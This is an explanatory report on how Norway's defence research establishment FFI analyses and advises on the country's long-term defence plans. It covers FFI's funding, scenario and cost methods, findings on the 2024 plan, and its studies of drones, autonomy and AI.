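# How the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) Advises on Norway's Long-Term Defence Plans

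## Who plans Norway's defence, and where FFI comes in

The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (Forsvarets forskningsinstitutt, FFI) is a research institute under Norway's Ministry of Defence. It dates from 1946, and its main site is at Kjeller, near Oslo. According to its annual report for 2025, it had 903 employees at the end of that year, 99 percent of them civilians. Its engineers helped develop NASAMS, an air defence system that Ukraine now uses. Other FFI researchers study what kind of armed forces Norway will need in ten or twenty years and whether the country can pay for them. Their work informs the government's long-term plan (langtidsplan), which sets out the defence sector's tasks, force structure (organisation, people, equipment and infrastructure) and budget path for the years ahead.

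Norway plans this far ahead because armed forces change slowly. Skjelland, Glærum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Forsvarsanalysen 2025* that investments in people, equipment and infrastructure take so much time and money that Norway can hardly look after its security sustainably without long-term planning. FFI normally looks 20 years ahead, while the current defence plan covers 12 years.

### How a plan comes about

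The Ministry of Defence (Forsvarsdepartementet) writes the plan. The government approves it in the Council of State, the formal meeting of the King and his ministers, and sends it to the Storting, Norway's parliament. The Storting's committee on foreign affairs and defence makes a recommendation, and the full parliament votes. The government approved the current plan, Forsvarsdepartementet's *Forsvarsløftet* (2024), roughly "the defence boost", on 5 April 2024. The committee gave its recommendation in Stortinget's *Innstilling fra utenriks- og forsvarskomiteen om Forsvarsløftet*, and the Storting adopted the plan unanimously. Forsvarsdepartementet's *Prop. 1 S (2024–2025)*, the government's defence budget for the following year, notes that this was the first time all parties in the Storting had backed a long-term plan.

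The plan covers 2025–2036 and assumes total defence spending of 1,635 billion kroner through 2036, in 2024 prices. By then the yearly budget would be 83 percent larger than in 2024. The Storting must still vote the money in each year's budget and approve large equipment projects separately. *Forsvarsløftet* (Forsvarsdepartementet, 2026), the government's March 2026 proposal to revise the plan, repeats the plan's priorities. The defence sector is to give priority to repairing critical weaknesses while also investing in situational awareness, a renewed navy, stronger air defence, and a larger army and Home Guard.

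The ministry collects advice before it writes a plan. The Chief of Defence, who heads the Armed Forces and is the government's senior military adviser, has traditionally delivered his own full recommendation, known as the military advice (fagmilitært råd). The government described his 2023 advice as the most central input to the current plan. It had asked him to prioritise the ability to carry out the most important and demanding tasks. The government also occasionally appoints a public commission. The most recent, Forsvarskommisjonen (2023), began in 2021 and reported in May 2023.

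The ministry has to produce a proposal that a government can defend in the Storting. The Chief of Defence speaks as a military professional and also has to run whatever force the Storting decides on. FFI's researchers, who have no political or command authority, advise both leaderships based on research into threats, costs, technology and military performance.

This arrangement may soon change. *Vil droppe samlet fagmilitært råd* (Brandt, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the Chief of Defence, Eirik Kristoffersen, sees no need for the advice traditionally given to the defence minister every four years. Dropping it would deprive the ministry of the only document in which the military leadership sets out its view of the whole force before a new plan.

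Planning continues after the vote, and FFI also helps carry out the plan. Under F25, a reform of how the defence agencies work together, the Armed Forces have overall responsibility for reaching the plan's goals. They work from an implementation plan (Forsvarets gjennomføringsplan), which the agencies develop together. In 2025 FFI researchers took part in the meetings that steer the project portfolio, and contributed applied research by analysing alternatives when the agencies had to weigh projects against one another.

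### From simulated battles to defence analysis

FFI became involved in long-term defence planning in the 1970s through computing. *Langsiktig planlegging i Forsvaret* (2010) is an account of this history by Ragnvald Solstrand, who headed FFI's systems analysis division from 1979 to 2004 and describes his account as subjective.

American military aid had helped build up Norway's forces after the war, but it wound down during the 1960s. By 1970 Norway had a much larger force than its own budgets could sustain. Solstrand calls this an "imported imbalance" and thinks it still troubled the Armed Forces forty years later, when he was writing.

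At about the same time, FFI got computers that could simulate combat in some detail. A small Systems Group under Erik Klippenberg wanted to see how the choice of weapons, procedures and tactics would affect a battle, perhaps even the outcome of a war. An internal report from 1970 sums up a year's work on a model of ground combat. The group had no master plan, and Solstrand doubts that it could have persuaded its superiors to accept one. Even so, the work seemed politically risky enough for FFI's director, Finn Lied, to supervise the group himself.

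Over the following years the researchers built a hierarchy of such models, which together simulated a defensive campaign involving all the main parts of the Armed Forces. They also developed budget simulation, which brought the future cost of a force into the same analysis. With both tools they could compare force structures by cost-effectiveness, meaning how well each one did in the simulated war relative to its cost. Solstrand calls budget simulation the key to influence, which makes sense because politicians already knew that the force was too expensive but had no way to see what they would lose by making it cheaper.

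The gap between goals and means led to the Defence Commission of 1974, for which FFI carried out its first defence analysis, an assessment of the force as a whole. The commission worked thoroughly, but in Solstrand's view its work had fairly modest consequences, because nobody settled the basic question of whether Norway should plan its forces from military needs or from likely budgets, and who should make that judgement.

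The effects of this omission became clear in the 1980s. The government sent its white papers to the Storting on schedule, but the hard decisions did not follow, and the gap between force goals and budgets kept growing. Solstrand writes that the Chiefs of Defence were unwilling to scale their ambitions down to realistic budgets. FFI spent the decade on methods and narrower studies and carried out no comprehensive defence analysis. Like most others in the field, it was poorly prepared when the Soviet Union broke up. The 1990 Defence Commission again drew heavily on FFI, whose analyses from the late 1980s to 1994 became a central part of the commission's groundwork.

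My reading of this history would be too neat if it credited the models alone, so it is worth separating access from effect.

FFI had the most access when a commission had to consider the whole force and needed someone to do the calculations. But access did not guarantee influence. In the 1980s, ministers and Chiefs of Defence did not act on the conclusion that the force had to shrink.

Solstrand concludes that good planning needs a balance between the ministry, the Chief of Defence and FFI, each contributing according to its role. He wants FFI to strengthen its independent, comprehensive contributions, because by 2010 it had not produced a fully independent analysis of the whole force since 1994. Part of his case is that FFI provides continuity. Officers rotate through planning posts and leave little written experience behind, and the ministry gained a major role in planning only in 2003,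 while FFI's researchers had worked on the same problems since the 1970s. Solstrand spent more than 40 years at FFI, so he is not a neutral judge of how much it should do, but his point about rotating officers does not depend on his loyalties.

### Today's mandate and money

The ministry sets FFI's terms each year in an allocation letter (tildelingsbrev). The current one, Forsvarsdepartementet's *Tildelingsbrev Forsvarets forskningsinstitutt 2026* (2025), has an overall aim of stronger defence capability through research, development, innovation and independent advice. Under it stand three goals:

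- research-based knowledge as a well-integrated part of the sector's decisions, plans and operations
- faster adoption and use of technology
- faster and better investment and procurement

Planning advice falls mainly under the goal about knowledge. The ministry expects FFI to support long-term planning, implementation planning, project portfolio management and force structure development, and to deliver its work in time to be useful. FFI must report twice a year on its role in steering the implementation plan and on the decisions it helped prepare. It must also survey its users on trust, relevance and how much they apply its work.

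For 2026 the ministry gives FFI a main grant of 375.2 million kroner. Of this, 245.3 million is core funding, which pays for long-term knowledge and for the duties in FFI's standing instruction. The rest covers more specific purposes, such as a laboratory that identifies chemical, biological and radiological agents and explosives.

In 2025 the grant made up 13.9 percent of FFI's income of 2.17 billion kroner. Most of the rest came from commissioned work and other activities that clients paid for.

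| Source of FFI's income, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|
| Defence sector clients | 48.4% |
| Other ministry payments | 14.3% |
| Ministry grant | 13.9% |
| Civilian and public clients, in Norway and abroad | 10.3% |
| Strategic research and development funds | 9.9% |
| Other | 3.0% |

FFI's income rose sharply in 2025, mainly because of support to Ukraine, and most of the new money went to activities that FFI finances but that are not research. As a result, the grant's share of income fell from 17.9 percent in 2024. FFI still clearly depends on the defence sector, since the ministry, the defence sector clients and the strategic research funds together supplied about 86 percent of its income.

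### The Defence Analysis

FFI now advises on the whole force mainly through the Defence Analysis (Forsvarsanalysen). The analysis comes from a project called Strategic Defence Analyses, which FFI set up in January 2021, as the Chief of Defence wished, according to the extended summary *Forsvarsanalysen 2025* (FFI, 2025). The first edition, summarised in *Forsvarsanalysen 2022* (FFI, 2022), appeared in 2022, and the fourth in February 2025. Each edition has a public and a classified version.

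The ministry was the project's client, and the Chief of Defence was the sector's main representative. According to Skjelland and colleagues, he also chaired the project council. The other members were the heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force, the head of the ministry's department for defence policy and long-term planning, and an FFI research director. The project ended on schedule in December 2024. The work continues in a similar project whose client is the Defence Staff, which supports the Chief of Defence.

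The 2025 edition had 16 authors, and its contributors included personnel from the Norwegian Intelligence Service. They tested the planned force against a portfolio of scenarios and estimated its cost. Their guiding principle is balance, which means the force must be able to carry out the tasks set by Norwegian defence policy and the defence budget must cover its cost. The Chief of Defence had asked for advice that was as concrete as possible.

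### How independent is the advice?

FFI's instruction requires it to give the political and military leadership timely, research-based and independent advice. Advice can reasonably be called independent if the advisers choose their methods, reach their conclusions without the recipient deciding the result, and can make unwelcome conclusions known. Advisers paid by the recipient can meet that standard, but it is harder because whoever pays them and sets the questions can influence the answers without editing a draft.

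FFI's formal arrangements appear to leave it open to pressure from the people it advises. The ministry appoints its board, except for two members elected by employees, and the defence sector pays for most of its work. The Chief of Defence, as chair of the project council, helped steer an analysis that assesses his own organisation's plans, and his staff has been the client since 2025. Every FFI project ends with a written statement from its council on whether the results were relevant and useful, which researchers who depend on the next commission have a reason to care about. None of this proves that anyone has softened a finding, but an outsider would have trouble detecting it if someone had.

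The main reply is that FFI publishes criticism of its users' plans. Less than a year after the unanimous vote, Skjelland and colleagues wrote that the plan's greatest weakness was that it gave everything priority. Under their cost assumptions, the money would not cover all the measures planned by 2036. They added that earlier plans had declared much the same aims without achieving them.

The parts of the report that are less comfortable for the military are better evidence of independence than its finding that the money falls short. That finding may embarrass a government, but a Chief of Defence can use it to ask for more. The report also judged the sector's ability to carry out equipment investments too low, and it advised making the existing force work first, then filling capability gaps, and only then adding volume. Service chiefs who want growth have little reason to welcome that order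 of priorities, and three of them sat on the council.

Another argument in FFI's favour is that its researchers can use classified studies and talk to people who know the actual state of the force. A university researcher has more distance but may have to guess at the readiness of a unit or the performance of a weapon. This access also means that outsiders cannot check much of FFI's reasoning. FFI estimates that about 80 percent of its activity is classified in some way, as are about 70 percent of its reports and external notes.

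Skjelland and colleagues call the Defence Analysis a "red team", a group of internal critics who challenge a plan to make it more robust. Such teams appeared in the American defence sector in the 1960s and for decades were best known for playing the enemy in war games, so that planners would not underestimate an opponent who makes his own plans. Today they also look for errors of judgement: overconfidence in a plan, too little attention to the outside world, and optimism about how long things take. FFI uses the Defence Analysis to look for assumptions that fail, problems and opportunities that planners have overlooked, and imbalances between tasks, structure and money.

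A red team needs some distance from the plan it criticises, though it does not have to be financially separate from the organisation. That distance is harder for FFI to keep. FFI's analysts say their analysis is more than a red team, because much of it is work that somebody has to do in any case, such as developing scenarios and calculating costs, rather than criticism. When this work goes into a plan, FFI's later criticism of the plan is partly a review of its own work. The principle of balance also limits what FFI can criticise, since it takes the tasks of the Armed Forces from government policy. FFI can show that the force cannot carry out those tasks, or that the budget will not cover it, but the test largely excludes whether Norway should have chosen different tasks.

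## How FFI tests whether a planned force is adequate and affordable

FFI bases its planning on three principles: balance, realism and a long horizon. Balance means matching tasks, force structure and budget, and looking at the Armed Forces as a whole rather than one service or weapon at a time. Realism means taking account of threats and technology, as well as what the force can do today and how its costs are developing. Because of the long horizon, each Defence Analysis covers the short term (up to 4 years), the medium term (4 to 12) and the long term (12 to 20).

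FFI tests a planned force mainly by comparing what it could do with what a set of possible crises would demand, and what it would cost with the expected budgets. *Norwegian long-term defence analysis* (Vatne, Køber and colleagues, 2020) describes the method for the first comparison. FFI has used this method in roughly the same form since 2006, and it closely resembles NATO's procedure for setting force requirements.

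### Choosing the scenarios

FFI wants its scenarios to be varied enough that a force able to handle all of them would also have the capabilities it needs in a real crisis. It does not claim that the scenarios will happen, and a real crisis will probably look different from them.

The analysts describe every threat by its actor, objective, method and means, and list the possible values of each. The 2020 version had two kinds of actor (states and non-state groups), four objectives, six methods and three levels of means, which gives 144 combinations. The analysts then remove contradictory combinations, such as a non-state group using extensive military force. They sort the rest into classes, such as limited attack or subversion, and write scenarios for each class that specify the opponent's goal, forces, plan and timeline.

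FFI updated its scenarios in 2022. Skjelland and colleagues group them by what they would demand of Norway:

- **Russian bastion defence:** Russia launches large operations to protect its nuclear forces in the far north.
- **Military strikes:** Russia attacks with more limited aims and over a shorter time.
- **Attacks below the threshold of military conflict:** non-state actors carry out the attack, though a state may be behind them.
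- **Military positioning:** other states operate near Norway in ways that strain Norwegian forces over time.

This procedure keeps planners from considering only the current threat. Vatne and colleagues point out that Russia was largely absent from Norwegian public debate between the end of the Cold War and the annexation of Crimea in 2014, while FFI continued to analyse an attack on mainland Norway. They argue that Norway could otherwise have discarded several important capabilities. This is FFI's account of its own foresight, but the general point seems right.

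The weakness of this method is that it sets no requirements for threats nobody thought of. Some omissions are deliberate. The 2020 portfolio excluded an invasion of the whole country, and it excluded nuclear attack because Norway leaves nuclear deterrence to NATO. To catch accidental omissions, FFI revises the portfolio and tests its conclusions against "wildcard" scenarios that it considers too far-fetched to include.

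FFI has also developed a method for judging which futures are likely. According to forskning.no's *Ny metode skal styrke langtidsvarsling i sikkerhetspolitikken* (2026), an article that FFI produced and paid for, researchers first map possible developments 15 to 25 years ahead, partly through workshops and interviews with experts. They then estimate how likely various developments are over the next three to five years. Such estimates could help with decisions about readiness and ammunition stocks, but are much less useful for choosing a frigate that will sail for decades.

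### From scenario to requirement

Once they have a scenario, military and civilian experts use a map to work out how Norway would respond. They divide the response into phases and tasks, and break each task down into capabilities. FFI then uses rules to calculate how much of each capability the task requires. For instance, the anti-submarine warfare capability needed to secure a shipping route depends on the length of the route and the level of threat.

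The requirements do not specify equipment. When Norway's frigates age, for example, FFI wants planners to ask how the country can best hunt submarines, fight surface ships and watch the sea. Vatne and colleagues argue that if planners instead ask how many new frigates to buy, naval personnel, shipbuilders and towns near naval bases have already got part of what they want.

Deciding how much defence is enough is difficult. Formal guidance from the leadership can be hard to get, so FFI partly has to interpret what the leadership wants. For the analysis of the 2024 plan, it chose what Skjelland and colleagues call a sober level of ambition. The scenarios with the heaviest fighting assumed a concept of denial, in which Norwegian forces concentrate on stopping the attacker from achieving its aims, even where they cannot control the area. The parts of the response also had to support each other.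 For example, land forces that move forward need protection from air attack.

The analysis depends heavily on expert judgement. The heads of the services took part in the 2023 scenario discussions, and they know better than anyone how their forces would fight. They also have an interest in which needs the analysis identifies for those forces. Vatne and colleagues acknowledge that personal judgement and lobbying can affect the results. Their remedies are to use numbers where possible, consult many kinds of expert, check each other's work and keep every step traceable.

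Map discussions also tend to produce only one course of events, even though a real conflict could go many ways from the same start. FFI has therefore increased its use of war games in which both sides act and react over several phases. Chance partly decides the outcome of each battle, so the analysts have to play the game more than once.

### Scoring the force and finding the gaps

FFI next breaks the planned force into elements, typically a ship, an aircraft or an army unit, and scores what each can do relative to a reference unit. In a fictitious example from Vatne and colleagues, the reference unit for anti-submarine warfare is a maritime patrol aircraft. Two frigates can do the same job as five of these aircraft, so each frigate scores 2.5.

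Suppose a scenario requires a score of 10 from the first day, and the planned force has three frigates and four patrol aircraft (these numbers are also invented). One frigate is needed more urgently to protect other ships from air attack, and another needs a week to arrive.

| Invented example | Anti-submarine score |
|---|---|
| Requirement | 10 |
| Whole force: three frigates, four aircraft | 11.5 |
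| After one frigate leaves for air defence | 9 |
| In place during the first week | 6.5 |

On paper the force has more than it needs, but in the scenario it has a *force structure gap* of 1 because the frigate cannot do both jobs. In the first week it also has a *readiness gap* of 2.5 because a ship arrives late, which brings the total gap that week to 3.5. One more aircraft would close the force structure gap, and keeping the late frigate at higher readiness would close the readiness gap without a new purchase.

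The scores come from simulations, rules of thumb or expert judgement, and small differences in them matter. If the experts had given each frigate 2 instead of 2.5, the force structure gap in the example would have doubled. A single number is also a crude way to compare a ship with an aircraft, and it works only if the two would contribute in similar ways in the scenario.

The real scores are typically classified, so readers without a security clearance can judge FFI's method but not its numbers. To help readers with a clearance follow the reasoning, FFI cites both open and classified studies in the public edition and stores its data and parameters in a NATO toolset.

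### What the method showed about the 2024 plan

Skjelland and colleagues compared the force planned for 2028 and 2036 with the scenario requirements. The results for 2028 had hardly changed from the previous year's analysis, because the large purchases come later. By 2036, the new equipment would close most of the gaps. The plan includes frigates with anti-submarine helicopters and long-range weapons against land targets, both of which are especially important for denial.

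The main exception is layered air defence, in which systems with different ranges protect the same place. The requirement had risen because the air threat had grown, and the planned purchases do not meet the higher requirement. In the scenarios with military strikes, where there is less warning, the Armed Forces would also have to keep much more of their equipment available for use.

"Most gaps" calls for some caution because FFI had not measured everything. It had examined electromagnetic warfare, the contest over radio signals, radar and satellite navigation, in only two episodes from the bastion scenarios, but still found considerable shortcomings. The plan would fix some of them, but far from all. Skjelland and colleagues also call logistics and secure communications understudied. Vatne and colleagues had warned in 2020 that the method might underestimate this kind of supporting capability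 because it is hard to quantify.

The result also depends on the level of ambition. Skjelland and colleagues acknowledge that their modest standard leads to few gaps in the long run. By that standard, the plan has more land forces and surface ships than the scenarios require. They do not conclude that the extra forces are superfluous, partly because the analysis does not measure how long a force can keep fighting and partly because NATO has its own requirements.

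Norway would also have to wait until some way into the 2030s before it could handle the most demanding scenarios. The Norwegian Intelligence Service estimated in 2024 that Russia could restore much of its conventional strength within three to five years of the end of intense fighting in Ukraine.

### What the force would cost

FFI calculated the cost of the plan from 2025 to 2044. It took the timing and size of new units from the plan, but used newer estimates from the procurement projects for the largest purchases. It used its own analyses for the cost of running today's force and the long-term need for upgrades and replacements.

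Estimated costs for 2025–2036 were 78 billion kroner, or 5 percent, above the planned budgets in 2024 prices. Investment accounted for the entire overrun, exceeding its share of the budget by 88 billion kroner, while operating costs were slightly below theirs. More than half of the investment overrun came from large projects at an early stage, including new frigates, a class of standardised naval vessels and long-range air defence. The pressure was greatest in the early years, with investment projected to be 97 billion kroner over budget by 2030. Spreading purchases out would ease that early pressure but would not make the whole plan affordable.

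Defence costs tend to rise faster than general prices because each generation of equipment has to be better than the last just to keep pace with opponents. A new frigate that must find quieter submarines and stop faster missiles will cost more than the old one, even if inflation is zero. FFI estimates this cost growth from long-term trends and includes it in its calculations.

Ordinary market pressure comes on top, as when many NATO countries order weapons at the same time. FFI did not raise its estimate for the recent surge in demand, because the surge was so new that there was too little data. It treated it as a risk instead, along with several others:

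| Risk, 2025–2044 | Possible effect on cost, billion kroner |
|---|---|
| Price growth | –35 to +225 |
| Underestimated operating costs | up to +155 |
| Early-stage investments becoming more expensive | about +130 |
| Exchange rates | –39 to +39 |

The figure for early-stage investments reflects experience that a project's cost rises by an average of 20 percent between the preliminary phase and the order to go ahead. The figure for operating costs reflects the still unknown cost of running many of the new systems. Investment makes up 45 percent of the cost over the 20 years, compared with 32 percent in 2015–2024, which may mean that the plan sets aside too little for operations. Because these risks apply to 20 years, they are not directly comparable with the 78 billion, but they clearly point towards higher costs.

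FFI can use the two calculations together to look for savings. The plan allows for up to 28 standardised vessels. Skjelland and colleagues found that Norway could buy fewer, still meet the minimum requirements in the scenarios, and save tens of billions of kroner compared with their own cost estimate. They did not recommend a number, since the vessels could also lay mines, carry supplies or contribute to NATO. By contrast, the plan's main remaining shortfall is in air defence, and closing it would make the budget problem worse. FFI also thought its cost estimate for long-range air defence was on the low side.

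### People and purchases

Vatne and colleagues note that the scenario method usually assumes the Armed Forces can carry out the plan. FFI therefore examines staffing and procurement separately in its Defence Analysis.

The plan adds 4,600 employees, 4,600 conscripts and 13,700 reservists by 2036. FFI projects the workforce year by year from recruitment, training, retirement and the rates at which people of different ages leave. The worst bottleneck is the supply of officers, who take years to train. FFI tested a solution in which about 500 specialists (experienced non-commissioned personnel) become officers within a couple of years. This would cover much of the shortage, but it would leave the specialist corps less experienced, raising the share under 25 from 42 to 48 percent. FFI had not examined whether the Armed Forces could train that many people so quickly.

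Geography makes recruitment harder. In 2023, 43 percent of military employees served in Norway's least central municipalities, where about 14 percent of the population lives. In a survey, 44 percent of military personnel said they wanted to live in or near a larger city.

To judge how much the defence sector can procure, FFI tracks the share of planned project milestones it reaches each year. The sector usually reaches 70 to 80 percent. By August 2024 it had reached 39 percent of that year's milestones, against a plan of 62 percent. A missed milestone does not always delay the equipment, so FFI also looked at final delivery dates. Half of the projects had postponed theirs during the year, by almost six months on average. The data did not include delays from earlier years, so the total delay is probably longer. The sector will now have to buy far more equipment, and buy it faster, than before.

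### Priorities and advice

Because of these shortages of money, staff and procurement capacity, FFI wants Norway to make the existing force work before it closes gaps and expands. The first step means providing spare parts, maintenance, ammunition and full emergency stocks, and filling empty posts. This order follows from the principle of balance, since a larger force is of limited use if the present one lacks ammunition. Some purchases take so long that they must start early, so expansion can begin before every problem in the existing force is fixed.

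The Defence Analysis 2025 also gives three main recommendations. The Armed Forces should manage their freedom of action, be able to meet a large-scale attack, and take care of climate and the environment.

Freedom of action here means the ability to change the plan. Many large projects are at an early stage, so Norway can still decide how many vessels to buy, how to arm the frigates and when to start. FFI wants the Armed Forces to keep an updated ranking of capabilities and to work towards a yearly review of whether the plan is still the best response to events. It has reason to push for this, because governments had promised more continuous planning for 16 years with very little result. However, Skjelland and colleagues at FFI admit that they had not been able to study the priorities in full.

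FFI advises Norway to agree with Sweden and Finland, within NATO, on a realistic concept for intense combat in the north in the event of a large-scale attack. The two previous editions also had a separate main recommendation on limited attacks and hybrid threats. FFI toned this down after finding that a force equipped for high-intensity war would largely meet the requirements of those scenarios too.

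FFI bases its climate advice on another projection. Without new measures, direct emissions from military operations would almost double between 2023 and the end of the plan period. FFI recommends looking into sustainable aviation fuel, among other things.

### Assumptions that could fail

All of these results rest on assumptions about the next 20 years. In December 2024 FFI held a workshop to identify the assumptions that, if wrong, would make the plan irrelevant or force major changes to it. The participants reviewed a list from two years earlier, which included the assumptions that the war in Ukraine would not spread to NATO, that the United States was Norway's most important ally, that large ships and vehicles would stay useful throughout their lifetimes, and that recruitment would continue much as before. They found that the risk of the assumptions failing had generally increased.

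For each assumption, FFI proposes ways to prevent a failure, notice it early or limit the damage. If the United States becomes less reliable, for instance, FFI recommends that Norway work with Nordic and European countries to reduce its most critical dependencies. These proposals are useful, but the public edition's section on robustness does not show how the gaps or costs would change if an assumption failed. For example, it describes American support as less certain but does not estimate how much more air defence Norway would need without it.

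In *The Defense Analysis 2025*, a comment for the news site High North News, Holm wrote that FFI was struggling to keep up with Donald Trump's changes to security policy. FFI had completed its analysis in December 2024 and updated only some facts before publishing it in February. Holm's criticism of FFI's speed is fair, although FFI had already listed the American alliance among the assumptions that could fail.

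FFI had started work on a 2026 edition by then, but does not appear to have published an open version. Its most recent public assessment is a much shorter one in its annual report of March 2026. FFI wrote there that the build-up costs more than the budget the Storting adopted in 2024, not least because equipment has become more expensive. It had described this risk a year earlier but left it out of its main estimate. FFI added that unless the budget grew, Norway would have to make hard choices or find solutions other than those in the plan. Two weeks later, Forsvarsdepartementet proposed increasing the budget.

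## How the studies treat autonomy, AI and other new technology

FFI's scenario method should in principle be open to new technology, because the analysts decide what the force must be able to do before they look at equipment. But someone still has to judge what an unproven system can do in a war, when it will be ready and what it will cost. FFI makes many of these judgements in separate technology studies and brings the most relevant findings into the Defence Analysis.

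### What counts as autonomous

A person steers a first-person-view (FPV) drone by watching the picture from its camera. An *automatic* drone follows fixed instructions, such as a route programmed before launch. An *autonomous* drone carries out a task without continuous human control and makes some choices itself, depending on what it meets. Skjelland and colleagues call a drone autonomous once its functions are so advanced that nobody can test every possibility, and therefore nobody can know exactly what it will do. People still set the limits within which it decides.

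Artificial intelligence (AI) has no agreed definition. The Norwegian defence sector's 2023 AI strategy uses the term for machines' ability to do things that have traditionally required human intelligence. Systems often combine AI and autonomy, but they can have one without the other. A program that finds ships in satellite images uses AI but has little autonomy if an analyst decides what to do about every ship.

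A *swarm* is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, and sometimes with crewed aircraft. The drones may be identical or carry different loads, such as weapons, sensors and radio jammers.

A drone that finds its own way while a person chooses the target is autonomous in navigation but not in targeting, so it makes more sense to describe each task than to give the whole machine one label. Even within a single task, the boundary between human and machine control can be unclear. If jamming cuts the radio link before the drone arrives, the person has still chosen the target, but the drone has to identify it. *Erfaringer fra krigen i Ukraina* (Diesen, Karlsen and colleagues, 2024), FFI's study of lessons from the war in Ukraine, mentions drones that an algorithm guides towards targets with a certain shape or other signature, so a person may have chosen only a type of target.

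| Drone | Who finds the way | Who chooses the target |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drone | Operator | Operator |
| Automatic long-range drone | A person, before launch | A person, before launch |
| Drone that finds its own way to a chosen target | Drone | A person |
| Drone that searches for a type of vehicle | Drone | A person chooses the type, the drone chooses the vehicle |

### How technology enters a plan

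An opponent's technology can change the threat and create a new requirement. FFI's *Technological trends and their impact on defence planning* (2020) described long-range, high-speed missiles as widespread outside the West. It noted that the Norwegian Armed Forces had no sensors that could detect an incoming ballistic missile and no missiles that could intercept one.

Technology can also provide another way to meet an existing requirement. Allied reinforcements that sail along the Norwegian coast need protection, which ties up escort ships. Diesen and colleagues sketch a land-based alternative in which sensors monitor the sea, trucks carry missile launchers that crews can hide in containers, coastal patrols operate drones on and under the water, and mines close the approaches from the open sea. This would free the escort ships for other tasks. The researchers call the idea a hypothesis and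 say it has no empirical support yet.

New technology can raise or lower costs. An FPV drone normally costs much less than a Javelin anti-tank missile, and its operator can stay further from the target. But the enemy can jam the drone's radio link fairly easily. Adding countermeasures, a night sensor or the ability to fly without the link makes the drone considerably more expensive, and it remains vulnerable. A planner who budgets from the price of today's simplest drone will probably underestimate the cost.

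Uncertainty about technology may also be a reason to delay a purchase. Frigates and army vehicles stay in service for decades, and FFI lists their continued relevance as an assumption that could fail. Skjelland and colleagues advise the defence sector to examine the risk of bad investments before it buys new main equipment for the Army and Navy. They do not recommend postponing any particular purchase, and waiting would harm Norway's defence if Russia rebuilt its forces in the meantime. Still, their advice strengthens the case for freedom of action.

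### The outlook in 2020

FFI published its report on technological trends in January 2020, two years before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It covered the short and long term, without saying how many years either meant. FFI found surveillance, missile threats, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum especially complex and uncertain for Norway, and it singled out six fields of research:

- advanced electronics and data processing, including quantum computers, which were far from ready for military use
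- new sensors
- AI, machine learning and large data sets
- autonomous systems
- chemistry and biotechnology
- ways to convert, collect and store energy

FFI expected the most radical changes where AI, large data sets, autonomy and sensors reinforced one another. Because Norway has large sea areas to watch, FFI was particularly interested in low-orbit satellites and in autonomous drones that could carry sensors far and stay out for a long time. It also mentioned swarms of armed drones.

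FFI recommended continuing to develop high-tech Armed Forces, fixing serious technological vulnerabilities, investing long term in the most promising fields, and building a stronger culture of innovation. It also proposed changes to planning. Long-term plans should focus more on describing capabilities, so that the sector has room to consider alternatives and introduce new technology. The sector should set aside money for experiments in which the Armed Forces, researchers and industry try out existing technology together. It should also consider when a ready-made product is good enough.

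The list of technologies still looks right, but it was so broad that it was unlikely to be wrong. FFI did not rank the fields or say when each would matter, so a planner could not have used the report to choose between more drones and another frigate, for example. FFI did foresee that a dramatic change in the relationship between price and performance could transform how countries organise their forces. But it did not discuss how to shoot down large numbers of cheap drones without running out of expensive missiles, a problem that the war in Ukraine has since made urgent.

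### The Defence Analyses before 2025

In the main recommendations of the 2023 and 2024 editions, new technology appeared mostly as a way to cut emissions. FFI wanted the Armed Forces to explore this use of technology in exercises, training and surveillance, and when planning new surface ships.

FFI's *Forsvarsanalysen 2024* identified five opportunities: technological competence, AI in support functions, distributed command, cooperation with the United States in space, and low-cost missiles. The support functions included maintenance, purchasing and stock control, where a mistake is usually less dangerous than in combat.

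In 2025 FFI turned its attention to AI in operations. It also considered cheap weapons both as a threat Norway would have to shoot down and as something it might buy.

### Lessons from Ukraine

The 2025 edition draws its lessons about the war mainly from Diesen and colleagues, who were wary of easy conclusions. If Ukrainian drones destroy a column of Russian vehicles, drones may have gained a lasting advantage over armour, or the Russian unit may have had a poor commander or neglected simple precautions. The group therefore looked for patterns that recurred across many cases, and judged separately how well each lesson would apply to Norway.

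The lesson with perhaps the widest consequences is that movement on land has become more dangerous, because both sides can now see and hit targets far behind the front. Diesen (2025), in *Is a Re-Conceptualization of Land/Air Operations Required*, argues that this favours defence, since attackers depend on movement more than defenders do. Launchers spread over a large area can all fire at the same point within a short time, but tanks have to gather near that point first, and the enemy can find and destroy them before they have finished.

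Diesen, a former Chief of Defence, concludes that armies should build their formations around long-range fire, counter-attack only units that this fire has already worn down, and gather their own troops only briefly. Air transport may then become more important than armoured vehicles. He goes further than the Defence Analysis, in which Skjelland and colleagues leave the balance between fire, movement and protection for further study.

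Russia failed to win control of the air despite having the larger and more modern air force. FFI thinks Russia's poor training and weak leadership of complex operations contributed, along with effective Ukrainian air defence. Norway can count on only some of these factors in another war, because it can train its own air defence crews but Russian pilots may improve.

FFI also stresses the importance of jamming, an older technology. Russian jamming has worked against many kinds of drones and against Western precision weapons, so if a force buys drones without preparing for jamming, they may fail when it needs them.

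### Swarms and flight safety

Autonomy is most useful when many drones work together. One person can supervise a large number if the drones avoid collisions and divide the work among themselves. With passive sensors, which do not transmit, they can operate where jamming blocks satellite navigation and where a radio signal would reveal their position. They can also coordinate an attack in ways that remote operators would find difficult or impossible.

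Skjelland and colleagues describe a possible future in which the crew of a combat aircraft decides what to attack, when and with which weapons, while the unmanned aircraft around it work out how to manoeuvre and combine their effects on the target. The crew would leave much more of the attack to machines than people do with a single drone.

Safety rules are a practical obstacle. The Armed Forces now keep crewed aircraft away from drones and weapons by separating them in time or space. Training with swarms may require pilots to fly close to armed autonomous drones, some of which will be heavy and fast. FFI says this will require a different way of managing safety and will challenge how Norway thinks about risk in peacetime.

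FFI recommends that the Armed Forces develop and test autonomy with Norwegian units in Norwegian conditions. It also wanted the government's coming drone strategy to cover swarms and a period long enough to include autonomous vehicles. The Ministry of Defence's *Dronestrategi for forsvarssektoren* has since set goals for countering drones, using them and connecting the organisations that develop them. FFI's chapter on swarms gives no number of drones, budget or date, so it is more useful as a research agenda than as a basis for deciding force structure.

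### Air defence that Norway can afford to use

The long-term plan adds four batteries of NASAMS, a medium-range system, to the four Norway already has. It also includes long-range air defence that can protect two areas against ballistic missiles. FFI's gap analysis shows that this will not be enough, so Skjelland and colleagues ask how Norway can get the most out of these systems.

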